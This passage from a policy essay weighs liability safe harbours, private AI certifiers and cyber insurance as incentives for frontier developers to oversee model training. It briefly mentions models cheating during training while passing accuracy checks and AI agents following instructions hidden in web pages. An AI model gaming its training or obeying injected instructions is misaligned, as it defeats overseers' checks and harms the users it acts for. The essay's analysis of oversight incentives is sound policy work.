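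Full immunity is the strongest form of protection, because the victim recovers nothing from the developer. A cap on damages lets the victim win but limits the payment. Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, a court assumes that the developer was careful unless the victim produces evidence otherwise. Ball prefers full immunity for misuse but would accept immunity only for smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, the developer would get either the presumption of due care or no protection.

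### What the protection is worth

Under strict liability, the developer in the worked example faces $120 million of expected damages even if it is careful. Full immunity for developers who prove good oversight would remove those damages. Oversight would then save the developer $200 million, the same as under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, and would be worth its $150 million cost.

A damages cap can achieve the same result. Write *K* for the most that a certified developer would have to pay. It adopts oversight if *C* + *p₁K* is no larger than *p₀L*, so the cap has to satisfy

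*K* ≤ (*p₀L* − *C*) / *p₁*.

Here that is $50 million divided by 0.6%, or about $8.3 billion.

| Protection for a careful developer, in $ million | Expected damages | Gain from adopting oversight | Expected harm left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | −70 | 480 |
| Cap of $8.3 billion | 50 | 0 | 550 |
| Presumption that victims overcome in one case in four | 30 | 20 | 570 |
| Full immunity | 0 | 50 | 600 |

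The presumption is strong enough if victims overcome it in fewer than about 42% of disasters. It has no effect under pure strict liability, where developers are liable however careful they were, so a legislature would first have to make care a defence.

Even full immunity is better for outsiders than having a careless developer and no safe harbour, a combination that leaves them with $800 million of uncompensated expected harm. But under full immunity, they would collect nothing from the developer after a disaster, instead of $20 billion.

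Immunity also removes any reason to do better than the standard. Suppose another $5 million of monitoring would lower the chance of disaster from 0.6% to 0.5%, preventing $100 million of expected harm. With the $8.3 billion cap, the developer would save about $8.3 million in expected liability and buy the monitoring, but with full immunity it would save nothing. A government that wants a safe harbour therefore has good reason to prefer the weakest protection that changes the developer's decision.

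These values fall quickly if the underlying liability is weak. Under a negligence rule, if courts would hold only half of careless developers liable, a developer without oversight expects to pay $100 million in damages. Full immunity can't save it more than that, so it would not spend $150 million to qualify. Ball's version covers only misuse, so starting from strict liability, it would change the decision only if misuse accounted for at least 58% of the disaster risk. Oversight of training is most useful against the rest of that risk, where the model itself misbehaves.

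### California's SB 813

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation and sponsored a California bill, SB 813. The early version would have let the state attorney general designate private certifiers. If an AI model was certified at the time of an injury, the defendant would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

The defence protected both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis also says that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

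Lawyers for injured consumers opposed the bill because of the immunity, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because it found terms such as "heightened care" unclear. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care that would cover only developers. A victim could overcome the presumption fairly easily, with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

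The legislature eventually dropped the presumption too. The law Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs, which developers don't have to use. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The consumer lawyers had argued a year earlier that courts could already consider such evidence, so the provision probably adds little protection.

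Supervision during training could have counted under the early version, because certifiers were to check a developer's practices both before and after release. Under Ball's framework, each IVO decides whether it counts, although Ball lists alignment and control methods among useful safeguards. The minimum criteria in the California law concern an IVO's ability to assess models "in operation", so an organisation might qualify as an IVO without knowing how to inspect a training run.

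Connecticut has adopted a pilot programme under which certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The programme starts in July 2027 and can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to BABL AI. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the programme's purpose as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, so oversight of training is not its main concern.

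### Protection in return for documents

Two other bills offered immunity without a certifier. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that June. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers rely on an AI product and its errors harm a client. The developer would have to publish the product's known limits, a model specification, and a model card describing its training data, tests and safeguards. The developer would lose protection for reckless or wilful misconduct, or if harm resulted from its failure to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

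The specification would include any guiding document the developer used in training and the instructions it gave to people who rated the model's answers. That is more information about training than most proposals require, but the developer would only have to publish it. An outsider could read what the raters were told to look for without learning whether they did the work well or whether anyone watched the training runs for cheating.

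Illinois's SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have covered far larger harms. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve an especially dangerous weapon, such as a biological one, or conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would have been protected if they published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release and published a report on their tests, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

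Supervision during training would have counted only if the developer promised it in its own protocol, so a developer that promised little could get the protection cheaply. A safe harbour with an undemanding standard is worse for oversight than no safe harbour. In the worked example, oversight would then save the developer nothing instead of $80 million, and the shortfall would rise from $70 million to the full $150 million.

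The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee in May 2026. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent safety audits from 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed competing private regulators before these bills, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another that is cheaper or easier to work with.

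The model contains no liability shield. Companies take part because the law requires it. The mandate includes a market that is supposed to attract investment in better ways of checking AI systems, which could lower the cost of oversight.

Supervision during training would clearly count as oversight. Hadfield and Clark want to move some of it out of AI companies, including part of the work of training models on people's ratings of their answers. They also give the example of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would license only testing companies whose methods gave high confidence that the model could not.

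The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that was pending in committee in September, follows a similar plan. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO, give it unredacted records and accept a report at least every six months. The IVO would also examine risks from models that a developer uses only internally, so it would have good reason to look at training. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day but no protection from lawsuits.

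### Lenient certifiers

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the independent verification organisation (IVO) that judges it. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that an IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that a developer who shops around will find a lenient one. Competition between IVOs would then lower standards, although it is meant to raise them. Weil thinks a liability shield makes this worse, because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the shield.

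In the worked example, a lenient IVO could let a careless developer avoid the whole $150 million cost of oversight and still receive full immunity. Outsiders would then bear $1,000 million of uncompensated expected harm, $200 million more than with no safe harbour. If no developer would otherwise have adopted oversight, outsiders gain from the safe harbour only if more than half of the certificates go to developers that actually carry out the oversight. IVOs would have to turn away at least three in four careless applicants to make skipping oversight unprofitable. Courts need the same accuracy under a negligence rule, but an IVO can inspect the records before anything goes wrong.

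Weil's main precedent is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose which agency would rate them, which put agencies under pressure to be lenient to win business. Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both companies collapsed. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and banned them from most consulting for the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

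Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical products for over a century and is now paid by manufacturers. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation while it worked for fire insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. People who buy electrical products also want them to be safe for their own sake, whereas much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it.

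### Replies to the objection

Supporters rely mainly on licensing, since a government can revoke the licence of an IVO that is too lenient. The FRONTIER Act would require this if models that the IVO had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Weil objects that a government able to second-guess an IVO's technical judgments would have less need for IVOs. Hadfield and Clark argue that it is easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. This is a good argument for AI in general but a poor one for frontier models, which only a few companies develop. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

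Ball expects developers to avoid lenient IVOs, because all of an IVO's clients could lose their protection if one of them causes a disaster. This threat is weak if the commission acts only after a disaster. If a lenient IVO has five careless clients, each has about a 4% chance of losing its protection because of one of the other four. If protection is worth $200 million, the expected loss is $8 million, far less than the $150 million saved by skipping oversight. Surprise inspections of IVOs would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

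**Liability for certifiers** would make an IVO pay damages when it negligently approved a developer. But an IVO is likely to be small. If it could pay at most $50 million, approving a careless developer instead of a careful one would raise its expected damages by only $200,000. An IVO would need much more capital for liability to deter it, which is part of Weil's case for replacing IVOs with compulsory insurance.

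**Random assignment** deals with the conflict of interest more directly, because an auditor gains nothing by pleasing a company that cannot hire it again. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this on industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Some plants chose and paid their pollution auditors as usual. Others got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants then polluted less.

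This evidence is encouraging, but the experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to remeasure than the quality of AI oversight. Random assignment would also remove the competition for clients that Ball, Hadfield and Clark want. California's law takes a smaller step by forbidding payments that depend on an audit's result, though a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

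Ball's strongest argument for a safe harbour is legal certainty. Without one, judges and juries with no particular expertise will set the first standards for frontier AI, in whatever order cases arrive. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Other technologies with many uses already have protection against claims over misuse. Victims of telephone fraud, for instance, can't sue the phone company.

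Certainty has some value even to a developer that expects to win. But in the worked example, removing the one-in-ten risk of wrongful blame considered earlier would be worth only $12 million, which is too little on its own for the developer to adopt oversight. Weil's objection also still applies, because a certificate from a lenient IVO would provide just as much certainty. A legislature could offer much of the same certainty by publishing a clear standard and assigning the auditors itself.

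## Whether cyber insurers managed to price security practices

An insurer that approves a careless customer may have to pay the resulting claims, so it has more reason to be strict than an auditor who depends on the customer for repeat business. It can also charge careful customers less, which a pass-or-fail certificate does not do. Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data loss since the 1990s. Their record is probably the best available test of whether this works, because computer security, like training oversight, is technical, changes quickly and is hard to judge from outside.

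### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an information company with a 1.5% yearly chance of a data breach that would cost it $170,000, so the expected loss is $2,550 a year. The insurer then adds its running costs, a profit margin and a charge for the capital it must hold in case of a bad year. One price list filed in California gives a premium of $3,630 for such a company, which would leave $1,080 for these additions. The comparison is rough because the loss figures come from a different source and $170,000 is a median. A few very large breaches would make the average higher.

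Finally, the insurer adjusts the price for the customer's precautions. Panda and colleagues cite an estimate that a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, costs $2,960 and reduces losses by 80%. An insurer that believed this and cut the premium in proportion would save the customer $2,904, nearly the whole cost of the firewall. The insurer may also need less spare capital, because prevention can make losses less variable, as it does in the mathematical model of *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025). But the largest discount that Panda and colleagues found was 25%, or about $908 here, which is too little to persuade a company to buy the firewall for the discount alone.

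### How insurers fight moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. If a policy pays for every breach and costs the same with or without a firewall, the customer has no financial reason to install one.

The simplest remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays itself, but it often adds little incentive to improve security. The firewall lowers the chance of a breach by 1.2 percentage points, so with a $10,000 deductible, installing it saves the company an average of only $120 a year in deductible payments.

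An insurer can also make precautions a condition of the policy. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), a report funded by the cyber insurer Coalition, describes a policy that gives customers 45 days to fix a known software flaw. After that, the customer bears a share of any loss the flaw causes, and the share rises at 90, 180 and 365 days. The condition is hard to enforce because investigators often can't prove which flaw let the hackers in, and sometimes no fix exists.

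Some insurers monitor customers during the policy by scanning their systems over the internet. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to fix it. But a decoy that a company has set up to trap hackers looks like a weakness in these scans, and a real weakness at one of its suppliers may not show up.

As a last resort, insurers can refuse a claim, but they seem to do so rarely. In 2022 the security company Sophos surveyed 5,600 IT professionals about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers had paid at least part of the cost in 98% of incidents where the victim had cover. In one exception that year, the insurer Travelers sued a manufacturer over multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a code. Travelers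 alleged that the manufacturer had claimed to use MFA widely but had used it only to protect its firewall. The case ended with the policy being cancelled.

### The case that pricing failed

Early cyber insurers tried to price security. AIG's 1997 policy cost $2,500 a year, or $1,875 if an outside body had certified the customer's website. In 2001 J.S. Wurzler, an underwriting firm, charged users of Windows NT 5% to 15% more, based on 400 security assessments it had done.

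As more insurers competed for business, customers could avoid a long inspection by going elsewhere, and insurers came to rely on short questionnaires instead. Mauro and Grossman cite a study of 96 pricing formulas that insurers filed in three US states between 2009 and 2016. Only 35% of the formulas considered security, and most of those used broad categories of risk. In 2015 the chief executive of a small business told a US Senate subcommittee that her company had adopted the government's recommended security framework, but that the insurer's renewal form had no place to report this. Her premium rose by 12% because the company's revenue had grown.

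Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk because they lacked information about it. Apart from breaches of personal data, companies rarely had to report attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers used questionnaires to find out whether a company had encryption or multi-factor authentication, but not how well it had set them up. Without a good measure of risk, they mostly based premiums on revenue and sector, so customers gained little by improving their security. Claims did not supply the missing information either. Lawyers, often provided by the insurers themselves, sometimes keep details of a company's safeguards out of the record, so insurers can pay for a breach without learning which precautions failed.

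*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why better checks did not spread. It reports on a focus group with 12 insurance professionals based in the UK, who said that insurers had too many small customers to inspect and that these customers saw close scrutiny as an obstacle to buying. Insurers' forms could also be crude. For example, a company that tested its defences every month might have to answer "no" when asked whether it did so quarterly. Underwriters met with large customers and relied partly on their impression of how well the head of security answered questions.

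Independent audits would give insurers better information, but Hanson and Straub (2026) conclude in *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy* that insurers still depend on what customers report because of the cost of audits. Hanson and Straub searched for research on external audits and premiums and found only five relevant papers.

Insurers then suffered ransomware losses in 2019 and 2020 that they had not expected. The average US cyber loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rose from 41% in 2015 to 67% in 2020. That was still slightly below the 70% for US property and casualty insurance as a whole, but some cyber insurers paid out more than they collected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. This shows that they had misjudged the overall level of risk, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't tell safe customers from unsafe ones.

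Trout attributes the losses to a side effect of the pandemic that few people foresaw, and notes that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to earlier levels. Because premiums also fell, higher prices alone can't explain the insurers' recovery. Better security could explain it, but so could fewer attacks or narrower coverage.

### Multi-factor authentication

After the losses, insurers could demand more because companies badly wanted cover. They sent longer, more technical questionnaires and resumed site visits to some large customers. Many began to require MFA. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports, for example, that Allianz refused to cover an airport that lacked MFA for remote access and had other weaknesses.

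In a 2024 Sophos survey, 76% of companies said they had spent more on security to apply for insurance. Sophos sells security products, and its survey measured spending rather than break-ins. But the Identity Theft Resource Center, which tracks data breaches, independently judged that multi-factor authentication (MFA) could have prevented four of the six largest breaches of 2024.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is the best example of insurers changing companies' security practices, but insurers applied most of the pressure by refusing cover rather than through pricing. Refusal is a much stronger incentive than a $908 discount, because a company that can't get insurance may lose customers that require their suppliers to have it.

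Insurers were also late to require multi-factor authentication (MFA). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that firmer minimum standards would have spread MFA earlier and limited the surge in ransomware. They blame competition between insurers for the delay.

### The best quarter of insurers

Trout and colleagues also argue that good insurers reduce losses. They report that the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market's ratio over eight years, although their chart covers only the seven years from 2018 to 2024. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They take this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents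 and would benefit if people believed that good insurers reduce losses.

Luck is one of several other possible explanations for the figures, because Trout and colleagues grouped the insurers by the same loss ratios that they then compared. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The best five in any year would still average about 23%, and the gap between them and the worst five would be about 53 points, as it was in 2019. The gap could also have widened in 2020 without any difference in skill. If every insurer's claims had risen by 40%, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74.

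High prices also produce low loss ratios. An insurer that doubles its premiums for the same cover halves its loss ratio, even if it prevents no breaches.

Selection is the hardest explanation for the low ratios to rule out, and Trout and colleagues themselves include it among the causes. If half of 1,000 companies have a 1% chance of a breach each year and the other half have a 3% chance, an insurer that attracts only the safer half will have a third as many claims as a rival that insures the rest, but there will still be 20 breaches a year. To the extent that selection explains the low ratios, then, they are not evidence that insurance made companies safer. Selection does show that an insurer can recognise a good risk, which the sceptics doubt, and a company that several insurers have refused has a reason to improve.

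They also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This comparison has the same weakness, because companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. A better test would check whether the same insurers rank in the top quarter of insurers year after year, and whether companies have fewer breaches after buying cover than before.

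### Linking precautions to claims

Insurers and brokers are among the few who can compare a company's stated precautions with what later happened to it. The broker Marsh McLennan did this in 2023 and found that companies that used automated tools to lock down their systems' settings were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than companies that did not. Companies that used MFA, the precaution that insurers had insisted on, were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and MFA helped mainly when companies used it for all important access. Pain and Romanosky cite another study, in which companies that regularly tested their attack response plans were significantly less likely to make breach-related claims.

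These are correlations, and a company that locks down its settings probably does many other things well. An insurer may not mind, because it only needs to predict claims. But once the precaution earns a discount, careless companies will adopt it too, and it may no longer predict claims well.

Pain and Romanosky wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies. They think insurers have improved their customers' security, but concede that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by risk, so policy terms often give companies with weak security little reason to improve. This concession is more persuasive than the favourable surveys in the same report because it goes against the industry's interest. Pain and Romanosky also point out that saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. In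 one survey, nearly a third of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their policy.

### The audit game

A discount based on a questionnaire rewards a company for saying it has taken a precaution. Panda and colleagues asked whether the threat of a refused claim could keep customers honest. They interviewed nine underwriters in the UK. Eight relied on forms that customers filled in, seven telephoned applicants, three used external audits and only one used on-site audits. The researchers also analysed 26 pricing schemes filed in California. Individual underwriters set the security discount case by case, up to 25% of the premium.

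They then modelled the problem as a game between a customer and an insurer. A share *φ* of customers have a firewall. The insurer knows the share but not which customers they are. The game has three steps:

1. The customer decides whether to claim the discount *d*. The insurer grants it without checking.
2. Chance determines whether the customer has a breach that costs *X*. The probability is *p* without a firewall and lower with one.
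3. After a breach, the insurer either pays *X* at once or first spends *a* on an audit. If the audit shows that the customer lied, the insurer pays nothing.

The table shows the results after a breach when the customer has claimed the discount. The premium *R* is $3,630, the discount is $908, the firewall costs *c* = $2,960, and an audit costs $5,000.

| Customer and insurer's choice | Customer's result | Insurer's result |
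|---|---|---|
| Has a firewall, insurer audits | *d* − *R* − *c* = −$5,682 | *R* − *d* − *X* − *a* = −$172,278 |
| Has a firewall, insurer pays at once | *d* − *R* − *c* = −$5,682 | *R* − *d* − *X* = −$167,278 |
| Lied, insurer audits | *d* − *R* − *X* = −$172,722 | *R* − *d* − *a* = −$2,278 |
| Lied, insurer pays at once | *d* − *R* = −$2,722 | *R* − *d* − *X* = −$167,278 |

Customers with a firewall always claim the discount, since an audit can't hurt them. The insurer never audits customers who don't claim it, because there is no lie to find. The only open questions are whether customers without a firewall lie and how often the insurer audits those who claim the discount.

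If everyone claims the discount, a share 1 − *φ* of the claims are false and an audit saves the insurer (1 − *φ*)*X* on average. Auditing is not worth its cost when

*φ* > (*X* − *a*) / *X*.

In that case the game has a simple equilibrium in which every customer claims the discount, the insurer never audits, and neither side would change its choice on its own. Panda and colleagues found quoted audit prices of $5,000 to $100,000. The insurer stops auditing when more than 97% of customers have firewalls if an audit costs $5,000, or more than 41% if it costs $100,000. The model assumes firewalls are as common among customers with breaches as among other customers. They should be rarer among those with breaches, so the model somewhat understates the value of an audit.

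When fewer customers have firewalls, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the insurer always audited, nobody would lie and the audits would be wasted, but if it never audited, everyone would lie. In equilibrium, customers without a firewall lie some of the time and the insurer audits some of the claims. Panda and colleagues put the share who lie at *a* / ((1 − *φ*)*X*), but their calculation compares auditing every claim with auditing none. If the insurer audits only customers who took the discount, as it does in the equilibrium, the share is

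*φa* / ((1 − *φ*)(*X* − *a*)).

If half of the customers have firewalls and an audit costs $5,000, about 3% of the others lie.

The insurer never audits if an audit costs more than the loss. If the discount is larger than the loss, a customer gains by lying even if they are certain to be caught.

### How large a discount the threat can protect

Suppose a customer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result. A lie earns it *d* for certain. It loses *X* only if it has a breach and the insurer audits, which happens with probability *pθ*, where *θ* is the share of such claims that the insurer audits. Lying does not pay if

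*d* ≤ *pθX*.

Even if the insurer audits every claim, the largest discount it can protect this way is *pX*, which here is 1.5% of $170,000, or $2,550. With a larger discount, a customer without a firewall gains on average by lying.

The $908 discount is below the limit, but the insurer would still have to audit about 36% of the claims from customers who took it. Panda and colleagues knew of only one case in which an insurer denied cover for this reason, and they infer that most insurers never audit. If they are right, even a small discount rewards lying. Companies that particularly fear a large loss would stay honest at somewhat larger discounts.

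The limit also makes accurate pricing difficult. The discount that fully reflected the firewall's effect was $2,904, more than the insurer could protect from lying applicants by refusing their claims. A proportional discount also refunds part of the insurer's costs and margin, while an applicant who lies risks only the expected loss.

The problem is worse when losses are rarer, because a liar is penalized only after a breach, while an honest customer pays for the precaution either way. If the chance of a breach were 0.15% instead of 1.5%, the limit would fall to $255, but the firewall would still cost $2,960. A larger loss raises the limit only as far as the policy covers it, because an insurer can't withhold more than it promised to pay. Premiums for rare, very large losses also tend to include more for capital. If the premium is four times the expected loss, a 25% discount already reaches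 the limit.

An insurer could avoid this problem by auditing customers up front, so that it can penalize those who lie even if they never have a breach. But a $5,000 audit costs more than this customer's entire premium.

### Which conditions training oversight meets

Cyber insurers had the most influence over precautions that were cheap, easy to define and useful to almost every customer. They also needed ways to check the precautions, past insurance claims to learn from, and enough bargaining power to turn customers away. Training oversight meets only some of these conditions.

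The cost of checking is less of a problem when insuring frontier developers than when insuring small companies. Suppose the developer in the worked example could insure the whole $20 billion it might owe. Without oversight, its expected claims would be $200 million, and if claims make up 70% of the premium, the premium would be about $286 million. Even a $5 million inspection would cost less than 2% of that, so the insurer could afford to read the training records and plant faults before any disaster.

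**The cost of the precaution** is a much bigger obstacle. The discount has to cover the full $150 million cost of oversight. The $70 million shortfall assumed that the developer would also save $80 million in damages, but the insurer now pays those. A 25% discount would be worth about $71 million. Even a perfectly accurate discount would be worth only about $114 million, because oversight reduces expected claims by 40%. Refusing to insure a careless developer could still work if the developer needed the cover.

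Nobody can check whether oversight works without the developer's cooperation. An insurer can scan a company's website from outside, but not its training runs. It would need access to the developer's records and permission to plant faults, as in the hypothetical contract condition.

**Evidence from claims** is almost entirely missing for AI. Hanson and Straub report that US insurers closed 38,496 cyber claims in 2024, yet experts still disagree about which precautions work best. If five developers each trained a model with a 1% chance of disaster, there would be one disaster in about 20 such rounds. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers use test results in place of past claims. This could work for common failures of AI agents, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into the chance of a $100 billion disaster. Oversight methods may also change before insurers can learn from them,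 whereas multi-factor authentication has remained useful for many years.

Insurers' bargaining power depends on whether developers need insurance. Cyber insurers could require multi-factor authentication when companies badly wanted cover and other insurers required it too. A frontier developer willing to bear its own losses can refuse both the policy and the inspection, unless its customers, its investors or the law require it to be insured.

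## The insurance AI developers can buy now

Most AI insurance on sale in late 2026 is for companies that use AI or build products on it. Developers of frontier models can buy little cover compared with the harm their models could do, so insurers have little influence over how these developers supervise training.

### Three kinds of customer

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions. A software company built the chatbot on a frontier model, which it rents from the model's developer. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient might sue the hospital, the software company or the developer. Each of the three would want different insurance.

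| Customer | Typical loss | What an insurer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company that uses AI | A shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop does not offer | How staff use and check the tool |
| Company that builds on a frontier model | Its AI agent leaks a client's data | The product's safeguards and test results |
| Frontier developer | Its model breaks into another company, or writers sue over its training data | Training records, if the developer agrees |

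Only the developer controls how the model is trained, so an insurer can reward the hospital for having nurses check the chatbot's answers, and the software company for adding filters, without affecting training.

### Silent cover and exclusions

Many AI losses fall under policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. Insurers call this silent cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. An invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, and a fake video of a chief executive ordering a payment may look like ordinary fraud. Other cases depend on disputed wording. When an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent follows them, a cyber policy might pay only if a court considers that "unauthorized access to a Computer System".

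Silent cover gives nobody a reason to be careful with AI, because the insurer charges careful and careless customers the same. Such cover may be growing quickly, since business spending on frontier AI rose by over 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two groups answered different questions, but their answers suggest that some underwriters are too confident in their customers.

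Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, wrote them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each one removes:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
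- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

CG 40 48 would probably exclude a claim like Wolf River Electric's, over a false statement in an AI search summary. Insurers would need one of the other exclusions for a claim over a death. They do not have to use any of them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions and expects them to start doing so soon.

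An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, which restores some of the customer's incentive to be careful. But victims may then have to rely on whatever the customer can pay.

### Mapping what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions, a total of 1,430 combinations. The 26 are 14 products or add-ons that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, and six exclusions. For each combination, three people independently judged whether the public evidence showed that the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no position. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious answer.

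Insurers are sorting AI risk by type instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. The German reinsurer Munich Re focuses on models that become less accurate. Armilla, an AI insurance specialist, and some Lloyd's insurers focus on false statements and broader liability. Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC emphasise intellectual property and technology errors, while Coalition offers help with deepfakes.

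The map probably overstates how much cover exists. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in its marketing, even though the contract might not pay, so they call the result an upper bound. The number 55 also depends on how finely security specialists divide up attacks, and several of the threats usually occur together. Most of the threats come from catalogues written for people who build, run or defend AI applications, so the map is a better guide to those customers' insurance than to a frontier developer's.

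Leung and colleagues put three cases outside conventional insurance. The first is an AI agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. Attackers can exploit this combination so reliably that the agent needs a safer design before insurance makes sense. The second is a company that deliberately exaggerates what its AI does, since insurers do not cover intentional wrongdoing. The third, which they argue is the only one that is new to insurers, is a failure in one frontier model that could hurt many of an insurer's customers at once.

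Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If a single model's failure would cause all the losses at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million either way, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of a model provider for now.

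That advice makes sense for insurers, but it removes one way they might encourage oversight. Suppose 10,000 software companies each paid $100,000 a year for cover, and insurers charged 10% less if the underlying model came from a developer with good oversight. If all the companies chose that developer, they would save $100 million a year in total. If the developer could raise its prices enough to capture 70% of those savings, it would recover the $70 million shortfall in the worked example. But an insurer that excludes the developer's failures has no reason to offer the discount.

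### A performance guarantee

Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which insures the performance of AI models. It mainly covers drift, in which the world changes after training and the model gradually becomes less accurate. A company that sells an AI tool can use the insurance to back a guarantee to its customers.

Before agreeing to cover a model, the insurer examines how well the model performs on data it was not trained on and how much the results vary. The two sides then agree on a measure of performance and a threshold. If the model falls below the threshold, the insurer pays an agreed amount or compensates for the resulting loss. Nobody has to prove negligence, because the insurer's obligation to pay depends on the measured performance.

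Insurers can use test results to set the price. In a hypothetical case, a company guarantees that its software reads invoices with 95% accuracy, and the insurer will pay $50,000 for each percentage point below that over the year. If tests suggest an 8% chance that accuracy will be 94% and a 2% chance that it will be 90%, the expected payment is 8% of $50,000 plus 2% of $250,000, or $9,000. The insurer adds its costs and profit to get the price.

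A steadier model with half the chance of each shortfall would reduce the expected payment to $4,500. But guaranteeing only 94% would reduce it to $4,000 without improving the model. A lower premium is therefore evidence of a better model only if the guarantee stays the same.

This kind of insurance works well for a narrow task with a correct answer. But a model that learned to cheat during training could meet its accuracy target for years and still do something dangerous that the contract does not measure.

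### Cover tied to AIUC-1

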